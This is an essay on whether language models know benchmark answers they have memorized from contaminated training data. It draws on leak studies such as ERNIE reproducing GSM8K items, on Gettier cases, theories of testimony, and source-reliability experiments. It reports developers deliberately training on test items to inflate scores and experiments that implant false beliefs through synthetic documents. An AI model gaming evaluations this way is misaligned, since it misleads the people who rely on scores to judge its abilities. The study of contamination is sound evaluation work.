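# Whether memorized and contaminated benchmark answers amount to knowledge

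## Benchmarks, leaked answers and the conditions for knowledge

Researchers test language models by comparing their replies with recorded answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used for this purpose. Each question or task is an item, and the answer recorded as correct is its answer key, or gold label. People write the keys, so a key may be wrong. Models are trained on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks appear together with their keys. A model may therefore be tested on a question that appeared, with its answer, in its training data.

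One such question comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems with 1,319 items in its test set (*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, 2026). In it, a robe needs two bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. The answer key gives 3.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a team from Xinxu AI and GAIR gave a different GSM8K item, about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Baidu's release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), gives the size of the model's training text as 33.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model solved the egg problem correctly. The team had switched off the signals that normally end a reply, so the model went on to write the robe problem, with a worked solution ending in 3, and then the next item in the test set, about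 a man who renovates a house. Neither problem was in the model's input. The team concluded that the model had trained on the test set, and it is hard to think of another way it could have produced the right items in the right order.

Now suppose someone gives this model the robe problem and it replies "3". The reply is correct, but the model may have produced it by halving two and adding the result to two, or by continuing text it had stored. Even if it continued stored text, it may still know the answer, because people know many things only because they once read them.

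### How answer keys reach training data

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, with or without their answers, in a model's training data. The most obvious route is through public code repositories, where researchers publish benchmarks for others to use and programs that gather web text for training pick up the files. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, describe how copies of a new benchmark spread quickly across repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, add blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, as well as developers who deliberately include test items to raise their scores.

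Some benchmarks use material that was public from the start. SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix bugs in real software, takes its problems from public code repositories that many model developers use for training, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026).

Benchmark items can also enter the training data after the first, largest stage of training, when developers fine-tune a model on smaller collections of questions with good answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, identifies two sources of these items, synthetic examples generated from benchmark problems and public datasets that happen to include a test set. The K2-Horizon developers searched all their training data for short runs of text that also occur in benchmarks and removed 88,625 documents. Matches made up at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of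 the data, so a benchmark can leak even when it is a tiny fraction of the text.

A search of that kind misses reworded or translated items. NVIDIA's engineers therefore had a second language model judge whether a training example would give an unfair advantage on a benchmark item. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that their data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning contained matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Several of those problems appeared in Chinese, and some of the Chinese versions asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The engineers removed these examples, which shared almost no wording with the English items but, in the paper's words, "still teach the answer". A model that had trained on them and then answered the English items would have done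 more than repeat a string.

### Exposure, memorization and a raised score

The claims that a benchmark item was in the training data, that the model memorized it, and that the score is inflated each need their own evidence.

Exposure means only that the model trained on the item. Verbatim memorization means that the model can reproduce a training text word for word when given part of it, which models cannot do for everything they train on. Reddy M and Karmakar ran web searches for 513 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the items, they found both the correct answer and much of the wording online. But they point out that presence on the web does not prove that a model memorized anything. OpenAI had more direct evidence about SWE-bench Verified. Every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original human repair or exact details of the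 problem statement for some tasks.

A model's ability to reproduce a benchmark item also does not prove that it saw the item in training. The benchmark WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and take opposite answers, so a model that sees one twin can often work out the other. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that all four of its models produced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande's items, and it does not treat those matches as evidence of a leak. A failure to reproduce items does not show that the training data were clean, either.

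ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of the GSM8K test items with their final answers. In a standard run it scored 91.21%, which drops to 17.21% if those leaked items earn no credit. The lower figure doesn't measure the model's real ability, because the rule fails it on four items in five whatever it can do, which limits the score to about 20%. The published figures imply that the model got about 92% of the leaked items right and about 86% of the rest. The 86% isn't a clean measure either, since some of the rest may have leaked without detection and the two groups may differ in difficulty. Still, the model may have memorized most of the test and could also have solved most of it without the leaked answers. In other cases the gain comes entirely from memorization. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) planted a mathematics test in the training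 data of small models and found that the improvement vanished when the problems were reworded or the numbers changed.

### Justified true belief and the Gettier problem

Whether the model knows that the robe takes three bolts depends on what knowing is. Until 1963 most philosophers who study knowledge accepted an analysis with three conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* sets out in roughly this form. A subject S knows a proposition p if and only if:

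1. p is true;
2. S believes p;
3. S has justification for believing p.

The third condition excludes lucky guesses. An examinee who picks "C" blindly on a multiple-choice test, and comes to believe that C is right, has a true belief if C is right, but hardly knows it. Most philosophers require only that the justification make the belief very probable, because if it had to make error impossible, nobody would know much about the world.

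That allowance leaves a gap, which the philosopher Edmund Gettier illustrated with two cases in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job.

- The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
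- From this Smith correctly deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
- In fact Smith himself will get the job. By coincidence he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he does not know it.

Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good reason to. He still does not know it, because the coins that make it true are his own and his evidence is all about Jones's coins. A Gettier case is any case like this, in which someone has a justified true belief but is right by luck and so seems not to know. Philosophers have proposed many extra conditions to exclude such luck but have not agreed on one.

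The answer to the robe problem, three bolts, meets the truth condition, but the other conditions for knowledge are harder to establish. It is unclear whether a model that continues a stored text believes what the text states, and whether a leaked answer key can justify a belief. It is also unclear whether an answer copied from a key that happens to be correct is right in the way knowledge requires, or only by luck, as Smith was.

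### The model and its evaluator

The person running the test might also gain knowledge from it. They want to find out something about the model, for example whether it can solve grade-school word problems, and they take the score as evidence. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after seeing the answer key. An examiner who has only the scores cannot tell them apart.

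Whether the model knows the answer and whether the evaluator knows what the model can do are separate questions that can have different answers. A student with the answer key may know that the answer to question seven is 3, while the examiner has no good reason to think that the student can do arithmetic. The evaluator can even end up in a position like Smith's in Gettier's example. Someone who hasn't heard about the leak sees a score of 91%, reasonably concludes that the model is good at word problems, and may be right, although the test could not have supported that conclusion.

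How much a leak matters depends on why the item is in the test. An item is a target item if the evaluator wants to find out whether the model has the very fact that answers it. Researchers have often tested what models know with sentences to complete, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The capital of Germany is __". If this is a target item, it is no objection that the model got the fact from its training data, because the only other way to get it would be to look it up.

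The robe problem is a sample item. Its answer doesn't matter in itself, but the examiner hopes to infer from a few hundred such items how the model would do on other problems of that kind and difficulty. If the model has already seen the answers, that inference fails, even if the model now knows them as well as anyone could. Angulo and colleagues argue more generally that prior access contaminates a score only when it lets the system reach the score by some route other than the ability the score is supposed to measure. Whether an item is a sample depends on the examiner's purpose. The item about Germany becomes one if the examiner asks for ten capitals to estimate how many of the world's capitals the model knows, and a leak of those ten would then spoil the estimate.

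### A survey of philosophers and computer scientists

In 2024, experts disagreed about what it would take for a language model to know something. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, worked out what each would require of a language model, and surveyed 105 people about the definitions. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. The respondents read about a scientist who proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements about what it means to know this, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

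| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief, where a belief must fit with the holder's other beliefs | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that has no analysis into belief and other parts | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue, that is, from aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
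| Belief that leads to correct and relevant predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The two groups differed most clearly over plain true belief, but they also differed over whether language models at the time had knowledge in practice. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups said that language models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). The philosophers' doubts do not seem to come from a general view that only people can know things, since only 22% of them denied that non-human entities can.

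These numbers record the opinions of a small group at one time, and the survey did not ask about leaked test answers. Fierro and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and 31% of the computer scientists is about a dozen people. The wording of the short statements may also have affected the results. The one for true belief left out the requirement that the believer accept what follows from the belief, and the one for predictions used the word "useful", which may have put some people off.

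The definitions help more with leaked answers than the vote does, because the same replies can pass one definition and fail another. Fierro and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the proposition and also affirmed that platypuses lay eggs, but then denied that mammals do. Its replies contradicted one another, so it failed the strict true-belief definition. When they asked it to explain step by step, it gave sound reasons, which was enough for justified true belief.

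A model can meet their test for justification by reasoning, or if researchers trace its answer to a training document that plainly states it. A leaked answer key is such a document, so the leak that makes the robe problem useless to the evaluator would, oddly, also justify the model's answer. The key would not be enough under the virtue definition, which also requires researchers to show that the model can tell reliable training text from unreliable text.

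Such disagreements have produced four views on whether a model knows an answer it has memorized. The testimony view is that the model knows the answer because it learned it from what people wrote, as a student learns a fact from a textbook. The recitation view is that the model only reproduces a string and believes nothing, so it has nothing that could count as knowledge. The luck view is that the model is right only because the answer key happened to be right, so its answer fails sensitivity and safety, the conditions with which philosophers have tried to exclude luck. The last view is that the model knows the robe takes three bolts but doesn't understand why.

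## The view that the model knows by testimony, as a student does

Testimony, in philosophy, is learning something from what another person says or writes. A student who reads in a textbook that Berlin is the capital of Germany learns it by testimony, as did almost everyone else who knows it. People also learn the dates of battles and most theorems this way, since few people who can state a theorem have worked through its proof. Philosophers argue about how testimony gives knowledge, but *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) reports that most of them agree that it does, and that people may need it to know as much as they normally think they do.

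A language model can stand at the end of the same kind of chain. Someone works out a correct answer and publishes it, a model trains on the text, and afterwards the model gives that answer when the question comes up. If a student at the end of such a chain knows the answer, anyone who denies that the model knows it has to point to a difference between the two. The difference can't be that the model got the answer from a text, because the student did too. Nor does it help that the text was an answer key, since cheats often know the answers. (The argument takes for granted that a steady disposition to give an answer can count as believing it.)

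### Forgotten evidence

The model usually can't name the document it learned from, but people often can't name their sources either. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, quote the philosopher Alexander Bird, who remembers the melting point of lead but not the experience of learning it. Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence, and it challenges the view that knowing something requires being able to recall one's reasons for believing it. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely keep track of why they first came to believe something, so they would have few beliefs left if they had to drop every one whose grounds they had forgotten.

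Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999) gives the best-known example. Sally once read in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman holds that she knows it. If she had read it in a tabloid and forgotten that, she would not know it, even though she could now defend her belief in exactly the same way. On this account, whether she knows it depends on how she came to believe it.

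For a leaked key, this means that two models could both answer "3" to the robe problem and defend it in the same words, though only one of them knew it. The model that knew would have trained on a key written by someone who had done the sum, and the other on a stranger's guess in a forum. Fierro and colleagues' document-tracing test for justification also depends on the answer's origin.

But Sally had evidence before she forgot it. She could see which newspaper the article was in, and she had some idea of how reliable that newspaper was. Forgetting doesn't explain how a model could know something if it never had such evidence, so the argument has to address the moment of learning.

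### Whether a hearer needs reasons to trust

Reductionists about testimony think that a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives their position as a pair of conditions. A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if:

1. the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons do not themselves rest on testimony;
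2. the hearer has no undefeated defeater, that is, no standing reason to think that the testimony is false or probably false.

Global reductionists hold that a hearer needs reasons to think that testimony is generally reliable. Local reductionists, most prominently Elizabeth Fricker, hold that the hearer needs reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, his record on such matters is reason enough, because the hearer has been able to check his earlier claims in person.

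A model trained only on text can't observe the world directly. All its reasons for trusting one document come from other documents, so for a fact like the capital of Germany it fails the first condition, whichever kind of reductionism we apply. For arithmetic, a model that can add could in principle compare a benchmark's keys with its own results and find that they are nearly always right, which would be the kind of track record Fricker wants. But ordinary training doesn't require this comparison, and a model that had solved the robe problem itself would no longer need its key.

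The trouble with the reductionist standard is that people often fail it too. C. A. J. Coady pointed out that hardly anyone has checked much of what they accept about history or medicine, and that checking one person's word usually means taking another's. Three-year-olds learn from their parents long before they could have any evidence that parents are reliable. A traveler who asks a stranger for directions seems justified in believing the answer without knowing anything about the stranger. Fricker exempts children from the standard while they are still developing. Someone could argue for exempting a model in training too, but the exemption makes sense for children because they grow into adults who do check.

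Anti-reductionists, including Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is an undefeated reason for doubt. In "Content Preservation" (1993), Burge bases this on the principle that a person is entitled to accept what is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. A correct answer key is intelligible and presented as true. If this entitlement extends to models at all, a model meets the standard when it trains on the key and encounters nothing that casts doubt on it.

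Fricker objects that the default view licenses gullibility, since it would justify a reader in believing a random blogger on an arbitrary website. This example is awkward for defenders of models, because training data include many such blogs. Some anti-reductionists therefore add that the hearer must watch for reasons to doubt, even if none turns up. With that condition, the default view also requires a model to be able to respond to signs that a text is unreliable.

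Other philosophers would deny at an earlier step that the model knows by testimony. They think that telling someone something gives that person an assurance, which is part of what justifies their belief. Nobody assures a model of anything by posting a file of test answers. But Jennifer Lackey has a good reply, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and an eavesdropper who knows the friend as well as you do overhears, it is hard to see how the eavesdropper's belief is less justified than yours. A model is in the eavesdropper's position for nearly everything it trains on.

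### The creationist teacher

A training corpus, all the text a model trains on, has no beliefs. This matters if many philosophers of testimony are right that a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only when the speaker knows it too.

Lackey's best-known counterexample is about Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the standard textbooks on evolution. She does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and so does not know it, but she teaches it to her fourth-grade pupils anyway. Lackey argues that the pupils, who believe her, come to know it even though she doesn't.

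If Lackey is right, a link in the chain can pass on knowledge without believing it. This matters for models because many of the links between a benchmark's author and a model are repositories, mirror sites and programs that gather web text, rather than people. But Stella's lesson came from textbooks written by biologists who knew their subject, so her case shows only that belief can be missing in the middle of the chain, not that it can be missing from the whole chain.

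Most answer keys meet this condition, since a person worked out the answers, as someone did for the problem about the robe. It is less clear that leaks through synthetic training examples do. If another model wrote the solution, the chain starts with a knower only if models can know things, which is the question at issue.

Some anti-reductionists go further and say that the hearer inherits the speaker's evidence. David Owens gives the example of someone who proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true. The friend's belief then rests on the proof, though the friend has never seen it. By the same reasoning, a model's "3" would rest on the arithmetic of whoever wrote the answer key. One objection uses the case of two detectives who each report that a crime had exactly one culprit, and who each have excellent evidence, but against different people. Anyone who hears only the reports has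 good reason to think there was one culprit, yet the detectives' combined evidence doesn't support that conclusion. So agreement between sources can support a belief even when the hearer doesn't inherit the evidence behind it, and a web corpus contains a great deal of such agreement.

A second case of Lackey's is more threatening to this view. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin tells him, truly and on excellent evidence, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes it, but he would have believed it just as firmly if he had massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know, even though Kevin knew and Quinn had no reason to doubt him. If training takes in text regardless of who wrote it and how good it is, a model is in Quinn's position with respect to a few trillion words of text.

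### Whether training weighs the reliability of sources

The basic training procedure doesn't judge sources. The model predicts the next token of a document, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the right prediction more likely, using the same rule for an encyclopedia as for a hoax. But if earlier training has taught the model to tell good sources from bad ones, text from a good source might still change the model's later answers more than text from a bad one.

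Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with artificial sources. They took facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases, and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, in two stages.

1. The first stage contained definitions, in effect "xyz is Cleopatra", and questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (queen). Each definition began with one of two random strings of six characters, which stood for two sources. Definitions from one source always agreed with the questions and answers. Those from the other never did, so an alias that it defined as Socrates would have answers that were false of Socrates.
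2. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, again from both sources. This time both sources were right, but the model had no questions and answers from which to learn that.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had come from the source that had been reliable in the first stage. They call the difference "small but significant", and it held over 20 runs, each with fresh strings. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. The model made more use of the reliable source's definitions when it answered questions, but it hadn't memorized them better, since it learned to predict the definitions from both sources equally well.

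When the researchers made the sources right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between them. When they made the link between source and accuracy 95% dependable, the model behaved uncomfortably like Quinn. It took up the good source's occasional false definitions more than the bad source's occasional true ones, although it had also trained on questions and answers that showed which definitions were true.

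In one test, the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, and it did better on definitions from a source new to it than on those from the reliable source. Taken at face value, this looks like trust by default with distrust learned from experience, which is roughly what anti-reductionists recommend. But the researchers could not explain the result, and when they trained the model in a single stage, the reliable source had a larger effect than the new one. A second result concerns forgetting. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect, while the model was answering a question, which source had defined the alias. The classifier succeeded when the alias came before the source in the definitions, but failed when they had their usual word order. In the usual order, the source had affected what the model learned but left no trace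 that the classifier could find, much as the *New York Times* did with Sally.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar experiment with a larger model, GPT-3-175B. The training text described 60 fictitious chatbots, with conflicting accounts of each one from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet's account. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's account 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all of the first 40, 100% when it had been right about 90% of them, 92% when it had been right about 75%, and 60% when the two outlets were equally reliable. The model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to get it to act on the more reliable one were inconclusive.

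In both experiments, a "reliable" source was one that agreed with the rest of the training text. Outside the laboratory, a source can agree with the others and still be wrong, and the models seem to respond to agreement rather than accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote biographies of 1,000 invented people in which texts in different styles contradicted each other about details such as birthplaces and employers. They trained LLaMA2-7B on both versions, then measured how often it gave the higher probability to the version from each style. A model with no preference would score 50%.

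| Styles in conflict | How often the first style's version won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

These preferences are sensible but weak, and nobody had trained the model to have them for the experiment. The preference for newspapers held even when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching styles. The preference disappeared when Li and colleagues added neutral texts that supported the newspaper and the novel equally often. When nine in ten of the added texts supported the novel, the model came to prefer novels. A model would presumably come to favor a leaked answer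 key in the same way if many websites had copied it, whether or not the key was correct.

Frequency alone can produce some of this effect, even when sources don't conflict. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), researchers trained models on a mixture in which one-eighth of the text was about invented people who appeared repeatedly, and the rest was about 100 million others who rarely recurred. The text about the second group severely slowed learning about the first. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, reduced the damage. However, none of the rarely repeated text was false, so the token marked text as worth storing because its content recurred, which is different from marking it as trustworthy.

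Work with real training text gives similar evidence. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address in front of it made training more efficient. Based on tests that included scrambled addresses, the paper concludes that the address mainly serves to group documents by source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses did as well on later tests as one trained on 100 billion without them. Labeling documents with a score for their educational quality made no noticeable difference.

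The worst result for the testimony view comes from experiments that train models on documents asserting falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* (2025) put a warning at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The warning weakened the documents' effect when the claims were egregious, but did nothing when they were more plausible. A wrong answer to a word problem is a very plausible falsehood. An anti-reductionist would count such a warning as a defeater. A student who read it and still believed the document would not know what the document asserted, even if that turned out to be true.

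Models can tell sources apart when they read them in a prompt. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to conflicting claims from individuals, though repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Models are worse at acting on the distinction. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarize a Reuters article and ignore unreliable material presented with it, but that material still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model is recent. Weighing a source in a prompt is also a different task from weighing it in training, where the model has no instructions about what to ignore.

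A model is not quite like Quinn, then. Training can make a model sensitive to sources, and larger models are more so, but they respond to agreement more than to truth and can fail to respond to a plain warning. How much this weakens the testimony view depends on how well people detect false testimony. Some philosophers cite evidence from social psychology that people do this poorly, and argue from it against demanding too much of hearers. If they are right, a requirement strict enough to exclude models might exclude many students too. But most students would heed a label saying that a page was false.

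### Reliability and the reply that models only transmit

Reliabilism offers a defense of the model's knowledge that doesn't require the model to judge its sources. Reliabilists, following Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say anything about the process. Gomes and Shyam apply this to language models, arguing that people created a reliable causal connection between the facts and a model's states by training it on what they had found out. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, similarly notes that on such views a system can give justified outputs if it reliably tracks the truth, even without understanding it. The paper leaves open whether models have justified beliefs, which several philosophers deny.

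Gomes and Shyam have a second, weaker argument. Players have learned from the moves of Go programs, and biologists from predictions of how proteins fold. Bird holds that evidence is knowledge people use to gain further knowledge, so if a program's output has served as evidence, it must have been knowledge. But a thermometer's reading also serves as evidence, and in that case the knowledge belongs to the person who reads it.

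The first argument is better, though a lot depends on how one describes the process that produced the answer. Learning from answer keys to grade-school problems is very reliable because nearly all the keys are correct, but learning from whatever is on the web is much less reliable. The training that produced the answer "3" could be described either way, and reliabilists have never agreed on how to choose the description.

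Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts part of the reliabilist case but tries to limit it. Hila borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable process, and reflective knowledge, which also needs a grasp of why the belief is well founded. Hila argues that models have something like animal knowledge but lack reflective knowledge, because they have no access to the reasons behind what they have learned. They pass on what other people have already justified and reproduce any errors in their training data.

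Testimony normally works by passing on what others have justified. Hila points out that students inherit most of their textbook knowledge by trusting the institutions that produced it. Engineers rely on equations they have not derived. If inherited justification is good enough for students and engineers, a model can't fall short of knowledge by testimony merely because its justification is inherited.

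Hila leaves room for a real difference between the student and the model. People who can't assess a claim can still assess its source, and Hila makes this a condition of reflective knowledge. A student can ask who wrote the textbook and stop trusting it after finding a few mistakes. The training experiments suggest that models do something like this, but unevenly. For a fact like the capital of Germany, students and models can do little more than assess the source. In the robe problem, both can also add one to two. Hila wrote in 2024 that models cannot evaluate evidence for themselves, but this is plainly no longer true for sums this small, if it ever was. A model that checks the answer key by doing the sum has a better claim to know the answer, but that claim no longer rests on testimony alone.

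## The view that reciting an answer expresses no belief

The argument from testimony depends on the assumption that a model believes any answer it gives consistently. On the recitation view, that assumption is false. A model that writes "3" after the robe problem has stored a piece of text and continues it when given the beginning. It can do this without believing that a robe needs three bolts, or believing anything at all. If knowledge requires belief, as most philosophers hold, it makes no sense to ask whether the model's answer is justified or only lucky.

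### Three things a reply of "C" could express

The problem is easiest to see in multiple-choice items, where the reply is a single letter. Suppose a leaked item asks for the capital of Germany and offers Munich, Hamburg, Berlin and Cologne as options A to D. The key gives C, and a model that trained on the item and its key replies "C". That reply could express:

- the belief that Berlin is the capital of Germany, with the letter as shorthand for the option;
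- the belief that the key gives C for this item, which a student could hold after buying a list of letters and never looking at the questions;
- nothing at all, if the letter merely follows that stretch of text in what the model has stored.

A belief about what an answer key says can be true when the matching belief about the world is false. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Germany and the key wrongly gives A, Munich. A student who had seen the key could know that the recorded answer was A, though Munich is not the capital. Similarly, a model said to "know the answer" may know what the key says without knowing the capital of Germany. An examiner who uses this question wants to find out whether the model has the belief about Germany, and the letter alone can't show that.

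Shuffling the options would help show whether a model believes the answer or has only stored its letter. A model that believed Berlin to be the capital would choose Berlin's new letter, while a model with only a stored letter would still reply "C". A student with a list of letters might also write "C", but could say what the list gave and would stop relying on it after learning of the shuffle. The student has a belief about the answer key, which is more than a habit of producing "C".

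Whole sentences about fiber are not enough to make a worked solution to the robe problem better evidence of belief than a letter answer, because a photocopy of the solution contains the same sentences.

### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that language models are a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have already found out. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into what they call bibliotechnism, the view that models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They defend the view against one objection, then raise another that they find harder to answer.

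The first objection is that models produce text that plainly means something, even though, on this view, no agent means anything by it. Defenders of the view respond by distinguishing basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have basic meaning because an agent with beliefs and intentions produced them. Each printed copy has derivative meaning because a suitable chain of causes connects it to what the biographer wrote, even if nobody supervises the copying. If a page of the book blew into a faulty photocopier, the copies would still be about Shakespeare, whereas sand that the wind happened to blow into the shape of the same sentence would mean nothing.

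A memorized answer key is the easiest case for this account. Lederman and Mahowald describe a toy model that chooses each word based on the thousand or so words before it. It copies passages from its training text, so its output means whatever those passages meant. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did something close to this when it finished the egg problem and went on to write out the robe problem. Its "3" means that the robe takes three bolts because the person who wrote the key meant that, and presumably believed it. The model need not believe it, just as a library need not believe the contents of its books. The account therefore explains why a recited answer looks like an assertion, and why a reader can learn from it, without attributing any beliefs to the model.

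The account also covers new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new, but still meaningful. The program copies the name from elsewhere and preserves the structure of the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve a more general feature, intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, so even new sentences can get their meaning from the training data. A correct answer to a reworded benchmark item would therefore not by itself refute the library account.

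### Names that nobody had used before

The harder objection is that models seem able to refer to things by new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and state some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If no training text used it for him, the model can't have inherited the reference by copying the name. Lederman and Mahowald also give a stronger case, in which a model makes a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. Nothing in the training data could refer to the picture, because it didn't exist yet.

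A defender of the library account could look for human intentions somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places.

- People rate models' replies during later training, and their goals might give the new names a reference. But models without this training also produce meaningful text, and probably do about as well at the naming task.
- Developers' intentions might do the work, as they do for a thermometer that displays a temperature nobody has ever thought about. But suppose that one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred to anything.
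- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had happened to generate the prompt.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they interpret it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option. Its weakness is that it counts too much as language. If a species of frog evolved to croak before wet weather with a sound like "rain", listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog wouldn't have said anything.

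If models have intentions, the problem is solved, because the model intended "Marion Starlight" to name Robespierre, much as parents intend a name for their child. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, but they also have some sympathy for the opposite response, which keeps the library account and denies that the new names refer to anyone.

The objection from novel reference doesn't apply to recited answer keys, because they contain no new names. A model could have intentions when it invents a name and still recite when it answers the robe problem, just as people who have beliefs can recite a poem in a language they don't speak. The recitation view needs to claim only that the model's reply to the robe problem expresses no belief.

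### Believing what one does not understand

People also repeat things they only partly understand, and often seem to believe them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, explains this by dividing beliefs into two kinds. An intuitive belief is one the mind freely uses as a premise without considering where it came from. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that supports it. Sperber writes the whole as V(R), where R is the statement and V is a context that validates it, such as "the teacher, who can be trusted, said that R". The person believes V(R) intuitively and R only reflectively.

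His example is Lisa, whose science teacher tells the class that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa has always taken "Sun" to be the name of one object, so she can't quite tell what the teacher means. But she trusts him, repeats the statement as true and concludes that there are many suns. Sperber says that she believes it and isn't repeating words she doesn't understand at all, "as she might a Latin formula". A student who accepts a theorem because the teacher states it also has a reflective belief, and may later hold it because of the proof.

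In this way, a belief about the key can lead to a belief about the world. A student who thinks the key is reliable and sees that it gives "C, Berlin" thereby believes reflectively that Berlin is the capital. The student who has only the letters can't form this belief, because they don't know which statement the letter stands for.

A model may have no belief that the answer key is reliable, since it can train on a key without forming any opinion of it. In that case, under Sperber's scheme, the answer is either an intuitive belief, which the model freely uses as a premise, or not a belief. A string that the model produces after one prompt, and that affects nothing else it does, would not be a belief under this scheme. This is probably the most precise form of the recitation view. The boundary is a matter of degree, though. Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting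 him on believing* gives the example of Bill, who believes that a budget deficit is bad but knows little economics. His belief is half-understood because he is committed to little of what it presupposes or entails. Pure recitation is the extreme case, in which the speaker is committed to none of it.

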